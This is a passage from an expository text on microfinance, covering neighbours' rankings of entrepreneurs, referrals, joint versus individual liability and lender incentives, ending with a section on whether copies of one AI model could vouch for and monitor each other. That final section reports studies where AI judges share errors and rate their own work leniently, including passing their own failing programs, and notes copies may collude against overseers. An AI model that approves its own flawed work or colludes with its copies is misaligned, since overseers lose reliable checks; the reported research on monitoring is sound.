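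### Neighbours' rankings in Amravati

Clients in South Africa revealed what they knew only through the one person they chose. It is more direct to ask people about several neighbours and check the answers. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) reports doing this with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in the Indian city of Amravati. Many were tailors, food sellers or grocers, and the average business earned about 4,500 rupees a month.

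The researchers put the owners into groups of about five near neighbours, who visited one another often. Each owner sat behind a privacy screen and ranked the group's members by income, profits and assets, and by how much a $100 grant (about 6,000 rupees at the time) would increase each member's profits. The researchers then gave the grant to a third of the owners, chosen by lottery.

The lottery was necessary because nobody can observe what the same business would have earned without the money. Among owners with similar rankings, however, the difference between winners and losers shows the average effect of the grant. On average, a grant raised profits by 9.4% of its value each month. The effect was much larger for the owners whom neighbours had ranked highest, as these figures from Hussam and colleagues show:

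| Neighbours' ranking | Monthly gain in household income, as a share of the grant | Monthly gain in business profits, as a share of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 30% | 24% |
| Middle third | 0% | 4% |
| Bottom third | −7% | 3% |

The gains for the middle and bottom thirds are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the gain at the top came from longer hours, since the grant increased highly ranked winners' work by about ten hours a week more than it increased low-ranked winners' work. Subtracting an estimated wage for the owner's time lowers the return for the top third to about 23% a month, which is still very high.

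Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced these results but found a coding error in the comparison between neighbours' rankings and other ways of selecting owners. After they corrected it, a statistical model using traits such as education, age and business assets predicted returns better than neighbours did. The third of owners whom the model rated highest gained about 26% a month in profits. Adding the neighbours' rankings to the model raised this to about 38%, so neighbours knew something that a detailed survey had missed. The comparison also somewhat favours the model, because the researchers fitted it to the results of the grants, while the neighbours made their predictions beforehand. Masetto and Ubfal found that the rankings separated good prospects from weaker ones more clearly among men than among women.

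The main limitation for a lender is that a high return does not necessarily mean a high probability of repayment. An owner who could invest 6,000 rupees very profitably may also take large risks or refuse to pay. Hussam and colleagues had hoped to compare neighbours' opinions of one another as borrowers with a local lender's records, but the lender had too few clients in the area.

### When a grant depends on the answer

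Neighbours had no reason to lie when they predicted the effect of the grants, because the researchers had not yet said that rankings could influence who won. Before the later questions about income, profits and assets, the researchers told half of the groups that the highest-ranked person would receive extra lottery tickets. The other groups believed that their answers were only for research.

When no tickets were at stake, an owner whom neighbours ranked 10 percentiles higher was about 2.4 percentiles higher in the true distribution. That difference fell to 1.7 percentiles when tickets were at stake, so the rankings were still informative, but about 30% less so.

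People tended to favour their relatives and close friends. The researchers identified friends by asking other group members who was closest to whom, which is harder to manipulate than asking people about their own friendships. Masetto and Ubfal found that men raised the rankings of relatives more clearly than women did, while both favoured close friends. The tickets were meant for those with the highest income, profits or assets, so some owners may also have ranked poorer neighbours higher to help them. But this would not explain why they favoured their own families.

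Hussam and colleagues tested two remedies. In some groups, members knew that the others would see their rankings. In some groups, the researchers paid for truthful answers using the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and a formula calculates the payment by comparing these reports. Under certain assumptions, people earn most by being honest, even if nobody can check the truth. The researchers did not explain the formula, but told participants that honesty would earn them an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage.

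The following figures, calculated from Hussam and colleagues' estimates, show how many percentiles higher an owner truly was for every 10 percentiles that neighbours moved them up:

| | Private, no payment | Public, no payment | Private, with payment | Public, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Extra lottery tickets at stake | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

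Payment more than doubled the accuracy of private reports when tickets were at stake. Making the reports public improved accuracy only when there were no tickets to win. Perhaps people were reluctant to lie when neighbours would see their rankings, but felt pressure to favour relatives who would also see them. Neither payment nor public reporting made people more accurate about themselves.

The evidence is less certain than VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019) suggests when it describes payment as having "virtually eliminated" the temptation to lie for friends. Averaged over public and private reports with tickets at stake, payment raised accuracy by 0.9 on the scale in the table, with a margin of error of about 1. Participants also encountered the payment scheme only once, so they had no chance to learn how to exploit it.

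Other details of the questioning mattered less. Some questions asked members to rank the group, so one person could rise only if another fell. Others let them put everybody in the top fifth of the neighbourhood. The researchers found no clear difference in how much people distorted their answers to the two kinds, although the second seems easier to abuse. Averaging the reports of several neighbours helped, because individual mistakes and favours partly cancelled out.

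### Who can recognise a good worker

In both South Africa and Amravati, relatives did better when their sponsors had nothing to gain from accuracy. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, found the same pattern in recruitment, and that some people are much better judges than others. In Kolkata, they hired 561 men for a short job arranging coloured pieces of cloth according to logical rules. They then offered each man a fee to bring a friend or relative who would be good at it.

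The researchers offered some men a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees for a referral, and others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees that depended on the recruit's performance. When the pair arrived, the researchers announced that they would pay the full bonus regardless of performance. The referrer therefore had no reason to encourage or reward the recruit during the task, so any difference in performance had to come from his choice of person. The early payment in South Africa served the same purpose.

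The larger performance bonus made men 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative and 8 points more likely to bring a colleague. These changes are large compared with the rates among men on the lowest fixed fee, about 15% of whom brought a relative and 13% a colleague. A relative is more likely to return the favour with a gift or loan, so a man gives up some chance of that when he brings a more capable colleague instead.

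On average, however, the recruits did not perform better. Only men who had done well at the puzzles themselves found better recruits, and only when their fee depended on it. A man who had scored one standard deviation higher brought a recruit who scored 0.04 standard deviations higher under a fixed fee and 0.41 higher under the larger performance bonus. The recruits' age, education, occupation and scores on standard tests did not explain the difference, so an employer would have had trouble finding the same people from their applications.

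Weaker performers seem to have lacked information rather than motivation. They too recruited more colleagues and fewer relatives when the bonus was high, but their predictions of how many puzzles a recruit would solve were almost unrelated to the result. The stronger performers' predictions were informative. The experiment cannot rule out that weaker performers also knew fewer capable people.

This may also explain why the South African clients did not choose better borrowers on average. Some may have been good judges of who would repay, but their choices would be hard to detect among those of clients who were guessing. Groups in Amravati may have been able to identify their own best judges. Members whom a majority named as the most knowledgeable gave rankings about 40% more accurate, though this difference could be due to chance.

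### Savers who knew that others would hear

The South African bonus shows that people can influence a borrower when they are paid to. Concern for reputation, which is part of the social collateral in Besley and Coate's theory, may work without payment. Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, studied the effect of reputation on savings instead of loans, so nobody had to pay a partner's debt.

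Researchers helped about 1,300 people in 60 villages in Karnataka, India, open an account and set a six-month savings goal. They randomly chose some savers to have a monitor, another villager who received updates on their savings every two weeks. In half of the villages, the researchers also assigned the monitors at random. They already had detailed records of who visited, lent to, advised and prayed with whom, so they could work out how well connected each monitor was and how close the monitor was to the saver.

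Having a monitor raised total savings by 36%. Savings rose by a further 14% when the monitor was one standard deviation better connected in the village, and by a further 16% when the monitor was one standard deviation closer to the saver. Both results fit the idea that savers care about their reputation, since a well-connected monitor can spread news to more people and a close one is likely to talk to people the saver will meet again.

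About 63% of monitors told other people about the saver's progress, and 40% of savers heard gossip about themselves. Fifteen months after the experiment, other villagers' opinions of how well a saver kept to her goals still depended on how well connected her monitor had been. Savers with monitors had also kept their higher savings and reported fewer emergencies they could not pay for.

Breza and Chandrasekhar allow for explanations besides reputation, since a well-connected or friendly monitor may also have given better advice or more frequent reminders. In the villages where savers picked their own monitors, those without a monitor saved about as much as those with one, perhaps because people talked more about saving and everyone overheard.

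The savers had also volunteered and wanted to reach the goals they had set. A borrower who would rather keep the lender's money has a stronger reason to resist her neighbours' opinion. As the edict in Kolar showed, neighbours may also think well of someone for refusing to pay. The experiment supports the claim that people change their financial behaviour when others will hear of it, but does not show that villagers always side with the lender.

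### Using peers without making them liable

The evidence that peers can change a borrower's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they can pick better borrowers. The South African and Karnataka experiments both found large effects after random assignment, and no one in either experiment had to guarantee another person's debt. A lender may therefore get some of the benefit of peer enforcement by paying a borrower's friend if the loan is repaid, without the risk that one default will make others stop paying. But a referrer who earns 100 rand will not cover the loss when a borrower cannot pay, whereas a liable partner might.

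How much peers' knowledge adds depends on what the lender already knows. The South African lender had credit scores and proof of a salary, while most businesses in Amravati had no comparable records. Peers' knowledge can also grow. *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026) reports early evidence from Ghana that networking among business owners produces information about them that may help direct support to the right people. Strangers placed in a lending group may therefore know more about each other after a few months.

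Joint liability gives a woman a reason to use what she knows about her peers instead of favouring a cousin, provided she expects the lender to enforce the guarantee. A lender can also pay for honest information directly. In Amravati, where no neighbour had to guarantee anyone else's debt, payments for truthful answers to the question about returns totalled about 17,000 rupees. That was roughly 40 rupees for each of the 450 or so grants, or less than 1% of a grant's value.

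## What group meetings achieve without joint liability

Green Bank's borrowers went on meeting every week after the bank dropped joint liability, and default hardly changed. One possible reason is that the women still helped each other when someone was short of money. De Quidt and colleagues call this voluntary help "implicit joint liability", and in their model it can work better than a contract that requires borrowers to help.

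### Helping a friend without being liable

Suppose two women who are friends each borrow 1,000 pesos, and the lender must recover an average of 1,080 pesos per loan. Each woman has a 50% chance of earning 3,500 pesos, a 30% chance of earning 2,000 and a 20% chance of earning nothing. The friends can see each other's earnings, but the lender cannot. The lender can punish default only by refusing future loans, either to the defaulter alone (individual liability) or to both women (joint liability).

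| What the two women earned | Probability | Loans repaid under individual liability, without help | Loans repaid under joint liability | Loans repaid under individual liability, with voluntary help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both earned something | 64% | Both | Both | Both |
| One earned 3,500 pesos, the other nothing | 20% | One | Both | Both |
| One earned 2,000 pesos, the other nothing | 12% | One | None | One |
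| Both earned nothing | 4% | None | None | None |
| Share of loans repaid | | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| What each woman owes | | 1,350 pesos | 1,286 pesos | 1,200 pesos |

The two kinds of liability differ most when one woman has earned 2,000 pesos and her friend has earned nothing. Under joint liability, the woman with money defaults on a loan she could repay because she cannot afford to repay both loans, as in Besley and Coate's model. Under individual liability, she repays her own loan and can borrow again. On average, a woman gets five loans before she loses access if nobody helps her, about six under joint liability, and ten with voluntary help.

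A woman who has earned 3,500 pesos still needs a reason to pay her friend's 1,200. The lender will not punish her if she refuses, but her friend may end the friendship. She therefore helps if

r ≤ δ × S

r is what she would pay on her friend's behalf, S is what the friendship is worth to her from the next loan onwards, and δ is how much she values money in the next round relative to money today. If δ is 0.9, the friendship must be worth at least 1,333 pesos, which is more than the loan.

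Joint liability depends less on friendship because a woman who refuses to help also loses her own future loans. In this example, those loans are worth about 4,700 pesos to her today, so she would pay the full 2,571 pesos even for a stranger. Joint liability is therefore better for women whose friendship is worth less than 1,333 pesos, and individual liability is better for closer friends.

If future loans were worth much less, women with weak ties would not cover for each other under either contract. They would then repay only 64% of joint-liability loans, because both women would have to succeed. For this reason, de Quidt and colleagues expect joint liability to be most useful where ties are of moderate strength. Joint liability also requires enough borrowers who can afford to repay two loans. If the chances of earning 3,500 and 2,000 pesos were swapped, borrowers would repay at most 76%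 of joint-liability loans, compared with 80% of individual ones.

### How close borrowers need to be

Friendships worth more than a loan may be rare, but in a larger group each member has to contribute less. De Quidt and colleagues simulated groups of five, using estimates of lenders' costs and small businesses' profits. In the table, the strength of ties is the total value of the friendships a member would lose by refusing to help.

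| Strength of ties, as a share of the loan | Repaid under individual liability, with voluntary help | Repaid under joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 98% |
| 25% | 98% | 98% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 98% |

Borrowers do about equally well under individual and joint liability when the ties between them are worth 30% of the loan. Under individual liability, they are 32% worse off if ties are worth 10% of the loan and about 5% better off if ties are worth 50%. A lender that does not know how close its borrowers are would therefore risk more by dropping joint liability than by keeping it.

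This advice assumes that members' incomes vary independently. In the simulations, joint liability lost its advantage when incomes tended to rise and fall together, because too many members failed at once for the others to cover their loans. The researchers also had no data on how much borrowers value their friendships, so the 30% threshold is hard to apply to a real village.

Group meetings can make it cheaper for friends to cover each other's repayments, even though friends can help each other without them. Suppose a credit officer's visit takes 30 minutes plus 5 minutes for each borrower. Visiting two women separately takes the officer 70 minutes, while one joint meeting takes 40. The lender can use the saving to lower the interest rate, so a woman needs less money to cover her friend's repayment. However, each woman spends 40 minutes at the meeting instead of 35.

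### Weekly and monthly meetings in Kolkata

Meetings may also turn neighbours into friends. Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013), in *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, tested this with Village Financial Services, a lender in slums around Kolkata, India. Between April and September 2006, they recruited 100 groups of first-time borrowers, usually ten women each. Every woman received an individual-liability loan of 4,000 rupees, or about $100.

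The researchers randomly assigned 38 groups to meet and repay monthly, 30 to meet and repay weekly, and 32 to meet weekly but repay monthly. A typical meeting lasted 18 minutes, and the women mostly chatted while they waited to pay. Many already knew each other as neighbours, but few were friends.

| Outcome | Met monthly | Met weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Times two members saw each other outside meetings in 30 days | 5.5 | 7.5 |
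| Pairs who talked about family | 23% | 30% |
| Pairs who celebrated the last Durga Puja festival together | 15% | 22% |
| Fellow members to whom a woman gave a lottery ticket | 28% | 35% |
| Women who exchanged money or gifts with neighbours or more distant relatives | 31% | 43% |
| Women who defaulted on their next loan | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The first four rows come from visits to the women's homes about 16 months after the first loan ended. By then the lender had cut its groups to five members, and 68% of the original pairs no longer belonged to the same group. They had kept in touch without the lender's meetings.

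The lottery tested whether women would share risk. Each woman had a 1 in 11 chance of winning shopping vouchers worth 200 rupees, and she could give free tickets to members of her first group. Adding a ticket for a friend reduced her own chance to 1 in 12 but gave the friend the same chance. If she expected the friend to give her half of any winnings, her expected gain rose from 18 to 25 rupees.

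Weekly meetings increased ticket-giving by 9.1 percentage points when the prize was four small vouchers, which are easy to share, and by 4.3 points when it was one large voucher. Feigenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that women gave tickets because they expected something back. But the margins of error are too wide to conclude that the two effects differ, so some of the women may instead have become more generous.

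The difference in default is the most important result for the lender. All the women had the same fortnightly schedule for their second loan, and the researchers counted a woman as in default if she still owed money 44 weeks after the due date. The reduction of 5.2 points has a margin of error of about 4 points and is based on few defaults, roughly 28 among the women who had met monthly and 6 among those who had met weekly.

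Weekly payments might have taught women better financial habits, whether or not they made friends. The groups that met weekly but paid monthly were meant to rule this out, but half of them met less often than planned because officers cancelled meetings at which they had no money to collect. Early cancellations were more common in heavy rain, so the researchers used rainfall to estimate the effect of meeting. They estimated that weekly meetings reduced default by 7.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.5. Because the default rate in the monthly groups was only 7.2%, the estimate is evidence that weekly meetings reduce default, but not a reliable measure of how much.

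The experiment does not show exactly how friendship reduced default. Friends may have lent each other money, or watched each other more closely and pressed each other harder to repay. *Do Group Dynamics Influence Social Capital Gains Among Microfinance Clients?* (Feigenberg, Field and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment in which social gains were smaller when members had different borrowing histories.

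Weekly meetings also took about 15 extra hours of each woman's time over the loan. For each client, they cost the lender about 85 rupees in officers' time and saved it only about 30 rupees in default. De Quidt and colleagues argue that borrowers who want to build friendships can meet on their own, so a lender that makes them meet more often usually leaves them worse off. This argument may not apply in Kolkata, where custom kept many women at home. In a survey of 50 borrowers, two thirds wanted more friends to spend time with, and women said meetings gave them a reason to go out.

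### What joint liability costs borrowers

Meetings take up borrowers' time whether liability is joint or individual. Joint liability adds the risk of having to pay for another member or losing credit because of her. In the example of the two friends, a woman has a 6% chance in each round of losing her access to credit even though she could have repaid her own loan. According to a VoxEU column on the Mongolian trial, a key reason lenders are moving to individual loans is that social pressure makes group lending onerous.

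Pressure is likely to be worst when many borrowers fall behind, as in India since 2024. Gupta (2026), in *India's 10 Million Microfinance Exits Test the Credit Boom*, reports from Reserve Bank figures that microfinance credit shrank for seven quarters before growing again in January–March 2026. By then, the share of loans 31 to 180 days overdue had fallen for five quarters, which suggests it peaked around the end of 2024. The number of borrowers fell by 7.8 million between April and September 2025, and by another 2.3 million in the first quarter of 2026.

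By October 2026, only 1.0% of the sector's 3.3 trillion rupees in loans was more than 90 days overdue, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi news report *कर्ज घटा पर वसूली में रिकॉर्ड सुधार* (2026). Struggling borrowers may not have recovered, however, because lenders can also reduce arrears by writing off bad loans and turning away people who fell behind. Gupta points out that there are no official data on where the missing borrowers went.

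M. S. Sriram, a professor at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, blames the microfinance crisis on rapid expansion and borrowing from several lenders at once, according to Webindia123's *Microfinance sector must prioritise responsible lending, sustainable growth after crisis* (2026). A woman who belongs to several joint-liability groups may have to guarantee other people's loans in each. But the national figures do not separate loans with joint liability from those without it, so they do not show how much joint liability contributed.

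A poor monsoon then threatened the recovery in some states, according to Business Today's *Microfinance's long road to recovery faces a monsoon test* (2026). In November 2026, a Maharashtra state minister warned microfinance companies against coercive debt collection in the drought-stricken Latur district. He said the government would ask the Reserve Bank to cancel the licences of companies that broke the rules (Deccan Chronicle, *Minister Warns Microfinance Firms of Action for Coercive Loan Recovery*, 2026).

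In a drought, joint liability gives a lender more people to press for payment but little extra money to collect, because the other group members have probably lost their harvests too. A regulator could punish a lender for its own conduct by cancelling its licence, but it is harder to stop a woman whose next loan depends on her neighbour's payment from threatening or shaming that neighbour.

### Why lenders moved away from joint liability

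The best evidence of a general decline in joint liability comes from de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2018), in *Commercialization and the decline of joint liability microcredit*. Among 583 lenders that had reported their lending methods at least twice, they found that the share of individual loans rose by about 5 percentage points between 2008 and 2014. They counted all other loans as joint-liability loans, although some group loans do not carry joint liability. They suggest that the growth of for-profit lending and greater competition caused the decline.

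A simplified version of their model shows how each could matter. Suppose projects succeed 80% of the time, and a successful woman earns enough to repay two loans. Partners who cover for each other repay 96% of their loans, so a non-profit lender that needs 1,080 pesos per loan can charge 1,125 under joint liability, but must charge 1,350 under individual liability. The non-profit prefers joint liability because it is better for borrowers.

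Joint liability requires a woman whose partner fails to repay to be willing to pay 2,250 pesos for both loans. Suppose that refusing would cost her a friendship worth 400 pesos and access to a non-profit lender worth 2,000. She pays, because she would lose 2,400 pesos by refusing. If a competitor opens nearby, losing access to the non-profit might cost her only 1,600 pesos. Refusing would then cost her 2,000 pesos in total, less than the 2,250 she would owe, so she would refuse and the non-profit would have to switch to individual loans.

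A for-profit lender charges the most that borrowers will repay rather than default. Before the competitor arrives, it could charge the same woman 2,000 pesos for an individual loan and collect 1,600 on average. Under joint liability, it could charge only 1,200 pesos per loan (half of 2,400) and would collect 1,152 on average. It therefore chooses individual liability, whereas the non-profit chose joint liability.

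Competition can have the opposite effect on a for-profit lender. If the women's friendship is worth 1,200 pesos, the lender collects these amounts per loan:

| What losing the lender would cost a borrower | Individual liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pesos | 1,600 pesos | 1,536 pesos |
| 1,600 pesos | 1,280 pesos | 1,344 pesos |

When competition reduces the value of the lender's loans by 400 pesos, the lender must cut the price of an individual loan by 400 pesos but the price of each joint-liability loan by only 200, so joint liability becomes the more profitable contract.

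The researchers tested these predictions on 548 lenders and found that for-profit lenders did use joint liability less than non-profits, and used it more as competition increased. But non-profits did not clearly use it less as competition increased. The data therefore give more support to the growth of for-profit lending than to competition as a cause of the decline. The data are also imperfect, because the researchers had to estimate competition from the number of bank branches and cash machines and the amount of credit in the whole economy.

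Lenders may also give up joint liability as they learn other ways to judge borrowers. De Quidt and colleagues cite a study by Ahlin and Suandi suggesting that lenders rely less on joint liability as the lenders age. Another possible reason is that loans grow faster than the value of friendships, making members less willing to cover for each other. In India, the average microfinance loan rose by 17.5% to 63,100 rupees in July–September 2026, Amar Ujala reported that November.

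### Who may still need joint liability

Some women may be willing to borrow with partners but not alone. In the Mongolian trial, 57% of women borrowed in villages with joint-liability loans, compared with 50% in villages with individual loans. Women with little education benefited most from joint liability and were 29% more likely to run a business at the end than similar women in villages without loans. The VoxEU column therefore warns that some borrowers may lose access to credit if lenders offer only individual loans. But joint-liability loans were new to Mongolia, and women in the individual-loan villages had borrowed somewhat more before the trial, so the difference in take-up may partly reflect unmet demand.

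*The Distributional Implications of Group Lending* (2010) is more sceptical. It studies borrowers who could repay but may choose not to, and concludes that joint liability alone cannot bring credit to people banks do not serve. Without social sanctions, lenders can offer their largest loans under individual liability. De Quidt and colleagues also cite Baland and others, who argue that joint liability suits wealthier borrowers better. These models do not include whether a woman is confident enough to borrow alone, which may be what mattered in Mongolia.

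Joint liability can also protect borrowers where a for-profit lender has little competition. In the second row of the table above, the lender takes advantage of the women's friendship by charging 1,400 pesos under joint liability, when it could charge only 800 if they had no ties. Individual loans would still cost them more, at 1,600 pesos. In *Microfinance, Social Capital, and For-Profit Lending*, De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2012) find that borrowers prefer joint liability in this situation under fairly general conditions.

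The case for joint liability is probably strongest where a lender has no credit records, cannot check on borrowers cheaply and does not know whether they would help each other voluntarily. In the simulations, joint liability kept repayment at 98% even when ties between borrowers were weak. A lender there could start with joint liability and offer individual loans once borrowers have a repayment record, while keeping joint liability for those who would rather not borrow alone.

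## Would copies of one mind select and discipline each other well?

The borrowers in the studies so far were separate people. In a copy group, they would all be copies of one mind, though they might diverge over time. AI models are the closest existing example, because a company can run thousands of instances of one model at once, each with its own task and memory. Nobody seems to have tried joint liability on such a group, so most predictions about it are inferences from economic models of ordinary borrowers.

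Those models give different answers depending on what partners have in common. Five kinds of sameness matter:

| What copies may share | Fresh copies | Diverged copies | What it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiness (p) | The same | Different if some have learned more or do harder work | Choice of partners |
| Knowledge | The same, including knowledge of each other | Each knows things the others do not | Choice of partners and monitoring |
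| Errors of judgment | The same mistakes from the same evidence | Old mistakes still shared, new ones perhaps not | Vouching and monitoring |
| Goals | The same in character, though interests may conflict | May drift apart | Enforcement |
| Outcomes (ρ) | Similar if they do the same work in the same place | Less similar as their work differs | Value of the guarantee |

Copies are least certain to match in their goals and outcomes. Two copies of a selfish trader have the same character, but each wants the money for itself. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect copying to produce identically motivated agents when the original has "non-indexical" goals, which do not refer to whoever holds them. For example, a copy that wants a disease cured does not mind which copy cures it. Two equally skilled copies with stalls in different towns have the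 same p, but their results may be almost independent.

### Trust within a clan of copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains that anyone with the right hardware could copy. All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans "more than we trust families or identical twins", so he expects clans to raise money, bear liability and bargain over wages as units. But he expects clans to favour their own members, causing worse problems than family nepotism does today. Ems would therefore rely less on professional experts, who might be protecting a fellow copy. He expects work teams to have a mix of information sources and ways of thinking.

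In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that copies made from one saved state could be trusted because they start with the same motives, which somebody can test thoroughly in staged situations before relying on any of the copies. Since experience might later change those motives, Shulman suggests that members could agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by fresh copies. Such a group could cooperate without courts. For treaties between rival groups, however, Shulman proposes joint monitoring teams with copies from each side, where every member can raise the alarm independently.

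Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related AI instances might share responsibility and reputation, much as a person today answers for what they did years ago. They also warn that threats of personal punishment may not deter copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, so the law might have to target the group's goals or its creators. They add that an attacker could experiment on one copy to find a psychological weakness, then use it against the others.

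These works are conjectures about future societies, and none of them models a loan. In all of them, copies would cooperate well, but in the lending models, partners who cooperate can either help the lender or collude against it.

### Choosing among identical partners

Peer screening works only if potential partners differ in risk. Fresh copies of one mind are equally risky, so a lender learns nothing from which of them pair up.

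The lender does get well-sorted groups, though. Copies of one mind are equally risky, while the Thai borrowers in Ahlin's study sorted only weakly by risk. Copies of a safe mind would get the full discount that sorting offers safe borrowers, if the copies' outcomes are independent. A mind that can copy itself also avoids a problem that safe borrowers face in small villages, where they are at a disadvantage because they can't partner with themselves.

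A copy group could also reveal its quality by the contract it accepts. When one member of a pair succeeds, its partner fails with probability (1 − p) × (1 − ρ). A pair with p = 0.9 will therefore accept more liability in exchange for a lower repayment than a pair with p = 0.6:

| Outcome correlation (ρ) | Most extra liability a safe pair accepts for 10 pesos off its own repayment | Most a risky pair accepts |
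|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 pesos | 25 pesos |
| 0.5 | 200 pesos | 50 pesos |
| 0.9 | 1,000 pesos | 250 pesos |
| 1 | Any amount | Any amount |

As correlation rises, the lender must demand more liability to tell the pairs apart. But once q exceeds r, a pair can save money by hiding a failure, which copies with shared money could do very easily. Under the earlier menu of contracts that kept q within this limit, safe borrowers paid only slightly less than they would on an individual loan that everyone took. That advantage disappears once ρ passes about 0.09, so accepting a guarantee would be a useful signal only from copies whose work is almost unrelated.

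The choice of partners becomes informative again once copies diverge. Suppose two of four copies have picked up bad habits, and their p has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. As in the earlier sorting example, sorted pairs would pay less in guarantees than mixed ones, so even copies that share their money would want to sort. To do this, they have to know which copies have changed. A copy starts out knowing the mind it came from very well, but it has to find out what has happened to its partners since, just as a neighbour would.

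### Five vouchers with one opinion

A lender might instead ask copies to vouch for a borrower. Suppose it asks five references whether a borrower is reliable, and each is wrong 20% of the time. All five will be wrong in 0.032% of cases (0.2⁵) if their errors are independent, but in 20% of cases if they all make the same errors.

The difference is just as large when the lender acts on the answers. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are reliable, and the lender accepts only those whom all five vouchers approve:

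| | Reliable applicants accepted | Unreliable applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Five vouchers with independent errors | 164 | Fewer than 1 |
| Five vouchers with one shared error | 400 | 100 |
| One voucher | 400 | 100 |

Five copies that see the same evidence and weigh it the same way judge no better than one. Even a little shared error makes it much more likely that all five are wrong at once. For example, each copy might be wrong 20% of the time, with a common cause deciding all five verdicts in one case out of ten and the verdicts otherwise independent. All five would then be wrong about 2% of the time, more than 60 times as often as with full independence.

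Giving copies different evidence would help. One could look at the borrower's accounts while another visits her stall, so a forged receipt might fool only one of them. But if the original mind was too easily impressed by a busy stall, every copy would be too.

AI models built by different companies already share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

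Kohli converts the overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. For fresh copies with identical errors, φ is 1 and the formula gives one vote, however many copies there are.

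Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose, but models also share errors on questions with more definite answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would produce a match one third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

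Shared errors do not prove that two models think alike, because a wrong answer can be tempting to anybody. They are still a problem for a lender or employer, since a vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

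All these results come from different models. Copies of one model probably share at least as many errors, although random variation can make their answers differ on a particular question.

### Monitoring a partner who thinks the same way

Copies could often monitor each other with little effort, because a copy can predict its partner by considering what it would do itself. They would therefore have less reason than ordinary borrowers to agree not to monitor each other.

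Free-riding would disappear if the copies also shared their goals. In the earlier project-choice example, a woman who gambled while her partner played safe gained less than her partner lost, so copies that care about the total would both play safe. Two copies of a selfish mind might still both gamble, as separate borrowers do, unless each realises that its choice will match its partner's or they can bind each other to an agreement.

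Even copies that decide together may go back to gambling if their outcomes are too closely correlated.

Understanding a partner's intentions also does not help a copy notice an honest mistake that it would have made too. Suppose a copy mistakes a risky project for a safe one in 20% of cases, and a partner of equal skill checks its choice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. When both have the error rate e and their errors have correlation c, it is

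e² + c × e × (1 − e)

The mistake gets past both in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, 12% at c = 0.5, and 20% at c = 1, the same as if nobody had checked. Ahlin and Townsend use a formula of the same form for the chance that both partners' projects fail. However, correlation in errors differs from correlation in outcomes, because two copies may work in unrelated markets and still overlook the same flaw in a business plan.

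Tests in which AI models judge their own work show how this could matter. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether computer programs would pass particular tests, 5,685 in all. They knew the results, so they could count how often a judge wrongly passed a failing program. Most of the models did this more often for their own programs than for those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1.8 times as likely to do so, and GPT-5 about 20 times. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so its mistakes were rare, but they were heavily concentrated on its own work.

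On a second set of tasks, with simple rules such as "no commas", the bias was smaller and statistically clear for only two models. A majority vote by judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The researchers connect the bias to a judge's ability to recognise its own output. It may also arise because a model that missed a bug when writing a program misses it again when checking.

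Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a similar bias with medical answers. Eight models from four families each answered 620 questions from practising American physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models showed this bias, including those whose answers the others ranked poorly. The bias does not depend on labels, since it weakened slightly when the researchers revealed which model wrote each answer on a subset of questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 0.5 to 0.6 positions.

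The medical study had no independent record of which answers were correct, so it shows that a model judges its own work differently than other judges do, but not that the model is wrong. This is still a problem for monitoring, because a model that uses the same standards to write and judge an answer will often approve of it, even without any motive to protect itself.

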